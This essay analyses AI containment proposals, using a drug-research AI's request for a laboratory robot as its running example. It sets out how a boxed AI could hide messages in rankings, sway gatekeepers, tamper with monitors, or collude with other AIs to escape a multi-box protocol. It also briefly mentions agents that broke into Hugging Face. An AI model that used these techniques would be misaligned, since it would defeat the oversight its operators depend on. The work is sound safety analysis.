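The disagreement is largely about how uneven technical progress is. Yudkowsky described three possibilities. Progress could be smooth, so that nobody gets far ahead even in secret. It could be steep, so that one party gets ahead unless everyone shares. Or it could contain cliffs, where a single discovery would let its owner take over even if everyone had shared until then. He thought nanotechnology was probably steep and AI had cliffs. An AI that gained a laboratory by deceit would have one among thousands if progress is smooth, but if there are cliffs, having one at the right moment might be enough to take over.

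Speed also matters. Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI to improve too quickly for any human response, and compared it to a nuclear reaction that doubles in a tenth of a second. "You can't count on warning, or time to react," he wrote. But he expected factory automation to increase gradually.

Some later developments support Hanson. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2008 that an ordinary computer does its own calculations rather than sending them to distant specialised processors. People who use language models now routinely send calculations to such processors. In the collaboration between OpenAI and Ginkgo, the automated laboratory still needed staff to prepare chemicals and load machines.

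Yudkowsky also thought that AIs of different designs would find it very hard to share what they had learned, so one AI's improvements would stay with it. Language models can share a good deal in ordinary English, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did on their message board. This helps rivals catch up with a leader, as Hanson expected. But it also helps AIs work together, whereas Hanson's list of conditions assumes that they compete.

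Interdependence can also help an AI. Although it hinders a factory that has to make everything itself, companies specialise and sell to strangers, so an AI with money and a connection could buy things it could never make. It would still depend on suppliers who can check an order and refuse it, as the software maintainer refused the malicious code. An AI might find it much easier to deceive one supplier with a small order than to deceive the hundreds it would need for something the size of an army.

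### What a catastrophe would still require

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, used a fault tree, a diagram from engineering that shows which combinations of failures would cause an accident. The accident in their tree is a global catastrophe caused by an AI that has repeatedly improved itself until it far exceeds human intelligence. Six conditions must all hold:

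1. Such self-improvement is possible.
2. Somebody builds an AI that can begin it.
3. Containment fails.
4. People fail to give the AI safe goals.
5. The AI does not develop safe goals by itself.
6. Nothing deters the AI from acting on its unsafe goals.

Giving an AI an instrument mainly affects the third condition. Barrett and Baum counted cameras and robot arms as part of an AI system, so connecting the robot enlarges the system that people have to contain. But they defined containment as anything that keeps the AI from gaining a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to dominate the world completely. By this definition, an AI could skew a drug study and write to strangers without containment having failed.

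Containment in the model includes safeguards besides the box. Other AIs, like the rivals Hanson described, might stop one that tries to gain such an advantage, and people might improve their own abilities enough to keep up. Limits on self-improvement could also prevent the AI from becoming superintelligent. The trade in computing capacity could weaken these limits, because one of the routes in the model is an AI that gradually obtains more hardware. Barrett and Baum noted a possible objection to this route, that an AI able to get more hardware than its designers intended could probably get most of the world's hardware at once.

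Barrett and Baum did not estimate any probabilities, because too many were highly uncertain. As an invented example, if each condition had a 50% chance of holding given the ones before it, all six would hold about 1.6% of the time. If granting instruments raised the chance of containment failing from 50% to 60%, the chance of all six holding would rise to about 1.9%. Both chances rise by one-fifth, and they would do so whatever the other five probabilities were, as long as the grants did not affect those probabilities. But the grants might affect them. Barrett and Baum cite an argument by Goertzel and Joel Pitt that connecting an AI to the world could make it safer in some circumstances.

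The tree also covers only disasters in which an AI first makes itself superintelligent. Mythos 5 approached real people without first making itself more intelligent, and a skewed study could harm the drug company's patients even if no AI ever became superintelligent.

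## Containment proposals and their limits

The strictest proposal for containing an AI would keep it from learning that anyone exists outside whom it could ask for instruments. In *The Singularity*, a philosophical study of machines that design better machines, Chalmers (2010) suggested that developers create the first such AIs inside a virtual world. Developers would write the laws of that world so that the AIs could act freely inside it but could not get out or affect the people running the computer. They would then watch the AIs in many different environments before deciding whether to give them access to the real world. Chalmers called the ideal version a "leakproof singularity".

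Chalmers then argued that a perfectly leakproof simulated world is "impossible, or at least pointless". An AI is useful to people only if it affects them. They must at least observe it, and observing it lets information out of the simulation. The observers could presumably also give the AIs internet access or effectors, and Chalmers noted that many of the benefits may depend on their doing so. He therefore worried most that people would choose to grant this access.

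Chalmers thought that an AI as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse would escape if it wanted to and could talk to people. Even if it had only read human texts, it could work out how to behave so that observers would want to release it. Developers would therefore have to stop information from leaking in as well as out. They could not talk to the AI or give it books, and they would have to avoid quirks in its simulated world that hinted at a designer. He suspected that such an AI might still find hints they had left without knowing it.

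Today's language models fail this condition from the start because they learn from human writing. The research AI also talks to the company's staff every day.

A detailed simulated world would need enormous computing power, and the computer would limit how fast the AIs inside could run. Chalmers considered a version that needs less computing power, with simple physics and the AIs' minds running as separate processes. These AIs would find it harder to change their own workings, since they would find no brains when they examined their bodies. If the AIs were conscious, Chalmers thought that switching off the simulation would be a form of genocide, although developers could slow it down.

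He still recommended an imperfect version for early AIs, because it should allow at least some period of observation and is "almost certainly safer" than giving them bodies. If they seemed benign, developers could allow limited communication and later connect them to real-world equipment. Only that last step would be very useful to the drug company. A simulated robot could test the forty compounds on simulated kidney cells, but the programmers would already have to know how real cells respond to write the simulation.

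### Precautions for an oracle

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom accepted in their 2012 paper that people would talk to the AI, and looked for ways to make the conversation safer. They warned against relying on a virtual world alone. Their precautions for an oracle included the following:

- *No manipulators.* The oracle controls no machinery, so it can affect the world only through its answers.
- *Inert barriers.* Walls and shielding separate it from everything else. A wall contains no software that an AI could learn to exploit.
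- *Narrow questions.* Operators ask about one well-defined matter, which leaves less room for unexpected advice.
- *Yes-or-no answers.* The oracle cannot argue, flatter or explain.
- *Resets.* Operators return the oracle to its original state after it answers, so it cannot carry a plan from one conversation to the next.

The first precaution rules out the robot, and the others restrict what the AI can tell the company. How much they restrict it depends on the form of the answer. An answer chosen from N possibilities can carry at most log₂ N bits of information.

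| Form of answer | Possible answers | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| The best of the forty compounds | 40 | 5.3 bits |
| The best five, which staff put in alphabetical order | 658,008 | 19.3 bits |
| The best five in order of merit | 78,960,960 | 26.2 bits |
| All forty in order of merit | about 8 × 10⁴⁷ | 159 bits |

At five bits a letter, a full ranking has room for a hidden message of 31 letters. An AI that used all of this space would produce a worthless ranking, and a chemist would probably notice. But it could instead swap neighbouring compounds that are nearly tied. Ten such pairs would carry ten bits and hardly affect the quality of the ranking.

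Limiting the size of an answer does not limit its effect. Suppose the company asks whether the data on file are enough to choose among the forty compounds, and the AI answers no. That answer is one bit and may well be true, but it gives the head of research a reason to look for a robot, so the AI has prompted a grant of access without asking for it.

The 2012 paper warned more generally that an oracle can have influence while confined if people act on what it tells them. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, described how such influence could grow. People may lack the time and confidence to check an adviser with a good reputation, and following its advice protects them from blame if things go wrong. Sotala's example was a robot that finds enemy snipers and points them out to soldiers. If the soldiers trust it completely, they are in effect carrying out its orders, and giving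 the robot a gun would only remove a formality. Similarly, if the drug company's technicians follow the AI's written instructions without thinking about them, they do much the same job for it as the pipetting robot would, except that they take four months.

Resets would stop the research AI from learning over months how the head of research reacts. They would also erase what it has worked out about the compounds, so staff would have to reload the results before every round. If they reloaded its old reports too, the AI could use those reports to leave notes for itself. Loading only the measurements would prevent this, but the AI would then have to repeat its reasoning each time.

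Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that operators should always use physical precautions but that these were not enough. They found the search for a complete solution discouraging but still thought an oracle should be easier to control than an AI that acts freely.

### Safe questions and software containers

In 1973 Butler Lampson described the confinement problem, which is how to let a program work on private data without letting it pass the data to anyone else. *Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2011) applied this idea to AI in response to Chalmers. It classified ways of communicating with an AI by how much information they let through, and proposed a protocol that would make hidden messages harder to send.

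Yampolskiy also suggested restricting operators to "safe questions". A question is safe if people can list every possible answer in advance without the AI's help, even though they do not know which answer is right. "Which of these forty compounds is best?" is safe, but "How could we find out which is best?" is not, because the answer could be anything, including a request for a robot. A company that asked only safe questions would never receive such a request, but it would also never hear about an experiment that its own chemists had not thought of, and such ideas may be a large part of why it uses the AI.

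Yampolskiy hoped that his protocol would delay harm while people benefited from the AI. He has since become more pessimistic, arguing that people cannot fully control advanced AI (Yampolskiy, 2022).

Babcock and colleagues focused on the software that would confine the AI. They checked the security records of the main products for isolating programs and found that researchers had discovered critical flaws in every one within the previous two years. They therefore recommended several layers of different kinds, so that a flaw in one would not defeat the others. These layers are needed even when the network cable is unplugged, because an AI that can tamper with its own test results or monitors can look safe without ever reaching the internet.

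Some layers would contain tripwires, which shut the AI down if it appears to be doing something dangerous. The container has to stop the AI from disabling the tripwires or learning what they are. Alarms can also create a problem, because a report of what set off the tripwire may include text the AI wrote, and a worried person will read it closely. Babcock and colleagues noted that the system might therefore have to leave out some details, although the investigator would then know less about what happened.

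They distinguished light, medium and heavy containment. Heavy containment permits only messages too simple to manipulate anyone. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, treats multiple-choice answers as effective but crippling containment.

A container can also be so strict that it becomes less secure. Babcock and colleagues feared that researchers who found a container a nuisance would break some essential part of it to get their work done, and the habits of Claude Code's users suggest that this fear is justified. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a strict container stops 99% of escape attempts when working, but frustrated staff disable it 20% of the time. It then stops about 79% of attempts overall. A container that stops 90% when working but is disabled only 2% of the time stops about 88%.

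Babcock and colleagues regarded containment as a way to test AIs while developers work on making them safe, and did not expect it to last. The drug company, by contrast, wants to keep using the AI for years, and every month of use is another chance for the container to fail.

### Several gatekeepers

A company can also make its AI's requests harder to approve by giving the decision to more people. Suppose the AI has an independent 0.3 probability of persuading each of three gatekeepers. The probability that a request is approved then depends on the voting rule.

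| Rule | Calculation | Probability that the AI gets access |
|---|---|---|
| All three must agree | 0.3³ | 2.7% |
| Any two must agree | 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ | 21.6% |
| Any one can decide | 1 − 0.7³ | 65.7% |

Requiring all three gatekeepers to approve a request makes access about a tenth as likely as it would be with one gatekeeper. If any of them can grant access alone, as when three people know the same password, access becomes more than twice as likely as with one. Even the strictest rule gives less protection if the AI can keep asking. Twenty independent requests, each with a 2.7% chance of approval, would give it about a 42% chance of succeeding at least once.

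These figures are correct only if the gatekeepers decide independently, which they don't if the AI finds one argument that sways everybody. In the extreme case, it finds such an argument 30% of the time and otherwise persuades nobody. Each gatekeeper still has a 30% chance of agreeing, but they always agree or refuse together, so the probability is 30% under all three rules, the same as with a single gatekeeper.

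A real committee probably falls somewhere in between. Suppose the AI has an argument that sways everybody 20% of the time, and otherwise persuades each gatekeeper independently with probability 0.125. Each gatekeeper still agrees 30% of the time, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3. But all three now agree about 20% of the time, more than seven times as often as in the independent case. Adding more gatekeepers would not bring this below 20%.

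The strongest argument for the robot is that it would save three and a half months, which is true no matter which gatekeeper hears it. To make the gatekeepers' judgments somewhat independent, the company would have to give them different things to judge. A chemist could check whether the data really leave the compounds tied, without reading the AI's case for the robot. A security officer could assess what the robot can do, without hearing why anyone wants it.

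Adding gatekeepers also increases refusals of honest requests. If each of the three independently approved an honest request 90% of the time, all three would approve it only 73% of the time.

### AIs that check one another

People who work in the same building will never be fully independent. *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (Negozio, 2025) proposes using other boxed AIs as the gatekeepers. Several superintelligent AIs of very different designs would sit in separate boxes, unable to communicate with people or directly with one another. Each could submit three things to a shared system: a proof that it is aligned, a request to change its own hardware or software, or a report that another AI has hidden a message in a submission.

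The other AIs judge each item without seeing one another's verdicts. If one AI asks for more memory, for instance, the others decide whether this would make it more able or more willing to escape. They gain reputation for correct verdicts and lose it for wrong ones, and the system terminates any AI found hiding messages. An AI leaves its box once it has a high reputation and several others with high reputations have accepted its proof.

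No person checks the verdicts, so the system has to infer from the pattern of agreement which AIs are honest. Negozio compared this to a professor whose students blame a flat tyre for missing an exam. The professor separates them and asks which tyre it was. Honest students will give the same answer, while liars who did not agree on one beforehand have to guess. The protocol similarly looks for the largest group of AIs that keep agreeing with one another, and treats its majority view as correct.

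Suppose each honest AI gets 10% of items wrong, independently of the others. Two honest AIs agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. Negozio assumes that any pair containing a dishonest AI agrees only 50% of the time. With ten AIs and 200 items, Negozio's proof then guarantees about a 99% chance of telling the honest group from the rest.

The 50% figure is the weak point. A dishonest AI planning a treacherous turn could judge 199 items honestly and lie about the one that mattered, and its record would look like that of an honest AI. Dishonest AIs also need not lie at random. If they all want to get out, each could independently approve whatever loosens the boxes, and they would agree without communicating. Negozio answered a similar objection by arguing that alignment has endless false definitions and only one true one, so isolated liars would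 not settle on the same definition. This is reasonable for arbitrary lies but less convincing for lies that serve a shared interest.

Negozio acknowledged that the proposal does not explain how to build the boxes or make the AIs different enough, that it needs a lot of computing power, and that more boxes mean more chances of an escape. If each of ten boxes had an independent 2% chance of failing, at least one would fail about 18% of the time. The protocol would also be useless for the kidney study, because an AI inside it is not allowed to tell people anything until it is free.

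### Whether a program could recognise harm

A computer program would not get tired or want the study finished, and it could perhaps examine an AI's code and allow the AI to act only if its actions would harm nobody. But Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argued in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; final journal version 2021) that no program can do this reliably for every AI.

The proof relies on the halting problem. Some programs finish and others run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine which in every case. If such a program existed, someone could write another that used it to predict whether it would itself finish, and then did the opposite. The prediction would then be wrong.

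Alfonseca and colleagues showed that a perfect test for harm would solve the halting problem:

1. Suppose a program called Harm always finishes, and always answers correctly whether a given program with a given input will harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Running T on an isolated computer harms nobody.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and then does something that harms people.
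4. HaltHarm reaches its harmful step only if T finishes. It therefore harms people if T finishes on I, and harms nobody if T runs forever.
5. Ask Harm about HaltHarm. The answer reveals whether T finishes.
6. This would work for every T and every I, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Since no program can do that, Harm cannot exist.

For example, T could check even numbers from 4 upward and stop at the first that is not the sum of two primes. To decide whether HaltHarm was dangerous, Harm would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, a number theory problem from 1742.

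Alfonseca and colleagues assumed that a superintelligent AI could run any program and take at least one harmful action. Under those assumptions, no test could judge everything such an AI might do. Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, concluded in the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines* that the containment algorithm is "unusable".

The proof depends on how Alfonseca and colleagues define containment. Their control strategy must stop the AI when there is reason to predict harm and allow it to act otherwise. Operators do not have to meet the second requirement. They can approve only programs they have proved safe and refuse all others, including every version of HaltHarm. A checker that refused everything would never approve a harmful program, and one that made exceptions for a few simple programs it recognised as safe would be of some use. CSER's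 *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, makes the related point that the theorem does not rule out practical work on safety.

Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply. They agreed that engineers can verify restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains. But they thought such methods could not come close to verifying an AI able to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change, because it would need powerful sensors, an unrestricted programming language and the state of the world as its input. They also accepted that people run billions of unverified programs every day without disaster, but doubted that this experience would carry over to a superintelligence.

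People can solve particular cases of an undecidable problem, as one of their illustrations shows. A "busy beaver" is a very simple program that writes as many symbols as possible before it stops. No method can identify busy beavers of every size, and in 2016 researchers still could not say whether about 40 five-state programs would ever stop. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the last of them with a computer-checked proof. Solving this case took decades, however, and an AI is vastly more complicated than a five-state program.

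The drug company could check what its AI sends to the robot without analysing the AI itself. A list of 500 pipetting steps contains no loops and always ends, and a simple program could compare each step with the permitted liquids and volumes. The program could not recognise a study designed to make the wrong compound look good, because nobody knows how to write a definition of harm that covers what a misleading measurement will do to patients years later. That limit has little to do with the halting problem, since the theorem assumes for the sake of argument that somebody has already defined harm precisely.

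### What safety is worth

All of these precautions make the AI less useful, and how much usefulness the operators should give up depends on how bad misuse could be. The drug company, for example, might choose between a sealed AI, one that picks from a fixed menu of robot tests, and one with full control of the robot.

| Access | Value of the results | Chance of serious misuse | Net value if misuse costs 100 | Net value if misuse costs 1,000 |
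|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed | 10 | 0.1% | 9.9 | 9 |
| Fixed menu | 13 | 0.5% | 12.5 | 8 |
| Full control | 14 | 2% | 12 | −6 |

The fixed menu is the best choice if the harm from misuse is set at 100, but sealing the AI becomes the best choice if that harm is set at 1,000. A laboratory that handles dangerous pathogens should therefore refuse connections that a kidney laboratory could sensibly approve.

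The benefits of access are often clear before the risks are. AISI said it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk when testing earlier models and had not revisited that judgment quickly enough as models improved. After the July 2026 incident, it decided that staff must justify internet access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default. It also promised monitoring that can block actions during a test, and checks that the task can be solved in the intended way.

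Requiring a justification makes someone think about each grant of access, which may catch those made out of habit. It might not have prevented the incident, because the agents had a good reason to be online. AISI is adding finer network controls, which it already used in its other evaluations. These should help more, since they limit what an agent can do with a connection even when there is a good reason for it.

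### AIs that nobody confines

Confining one AI, even perfectly, does not confine any others. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes on LessWrong, asked defenders of oracles what difference it would make for the first advanced AIs to be oracles if dangerous ones followed immediately. Once people knew how to build an oracle, somebody would fail to contain theirs or would deliberately turn it into an agent. If 20 organisations each had an independent 95% chance of keeping their AI confined, the chance that all 20 would succeed is only about 36%.

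Sotala made the same objection and listed reasons why people might free an AI on purpose. A company might do it to keep up with competitors, even at considerable risk. Trading firms already trust software with enormous sums, although Knight Capital lost $440 million through a glitch in 2012. Others might free an AI because they believe that confinement is wrong or that their AI is safe. Someone close to death might release a dangerous AI for even a small chance of a cure. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) added criminals and terrorists to the list.

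In his reply to commentators on *The Singularity*, Chalmers praised Yampolskiy's analysis but questioned the view that people should never release an AI, even one they have reason to think benign. He argued that somebody will probably build an unconfined AI sooner or later, and that it would be better if the first one were benign.

Defenders of oracles have replied that a confined AI could provide time for safety research. An organisation that had the only one for six months might use it to work out how to build a safe AI, and could run experiments that would be too dangerous with an unconfined AI. This argument assumes that the organisation has a lead over others and uses it well. Critics also worry that published rules for confining AIs could make building them seem safer than it is.

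This objection matters more for the future of humanity than for the drug company. Even if a rival has an unconfined AI, the company benefits just as much from preventing its own AI from distorting a kidney study.

### The request for the laboratory robot

The company could combine several of these proposals and get most of what the robot offers without connecting the AI to it. Its chemists would write a standard test in advance, with fixed doses and a fixed plate layout. In every round, the AI would choose only which ten of the forty compounds to test. This is a safe question in Yampolskiy's sense, because people can list every possible answer. Staff would carry the choice to the robot's own computer, run the test and load the measurements into the box.

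If the AI could choose only which ten of forty compounds to test, it would have much less room for hidden messages than if it could fill the plate itself. A choice of ten compounds from forty carries about 30 bits, or six letters, while choosing any of the forty compounds at any of five doses for each of a plate's 96 wells could carry about 734 bits, or nearly 150 letters. Under the more limited arrangement, the AI would also have no connection through which to reach anything else in the laboratory.

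Suppose the study takes ten rounds and each needs an extra working day for a chemist to check the choice and carry the files. The study would then take four weeks instead of two, while technicians working alone would need four months. The fixed layout would also make some rounds less informative, and the AI could not propose a kind of test that the chemists had left out. Designs that remove the AI's reason to want the robot would suit this study poorly, because it runs over many rounds.

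If the AI then reported that the menu was too narrow, the company would have a new request to consider. A chemist could identify the missing measurement and add one test to the menu, while the security officer considered only what that test would let the robot do. The head of research, who wanted the robot from the beginning, should probably not count as an independent gatekeeper.

None of this would stop the AI from favouring a compound by choosing which others to test. The company could reduce that risk by adding to each round five compounds picked at random from the thirty the AI had not chosen. A good compound that the AI always avoided would then have about an 84% chance of being tested at least once in ten rounds. The company would pay for 50% more tests, and the robot would need more time to run them.
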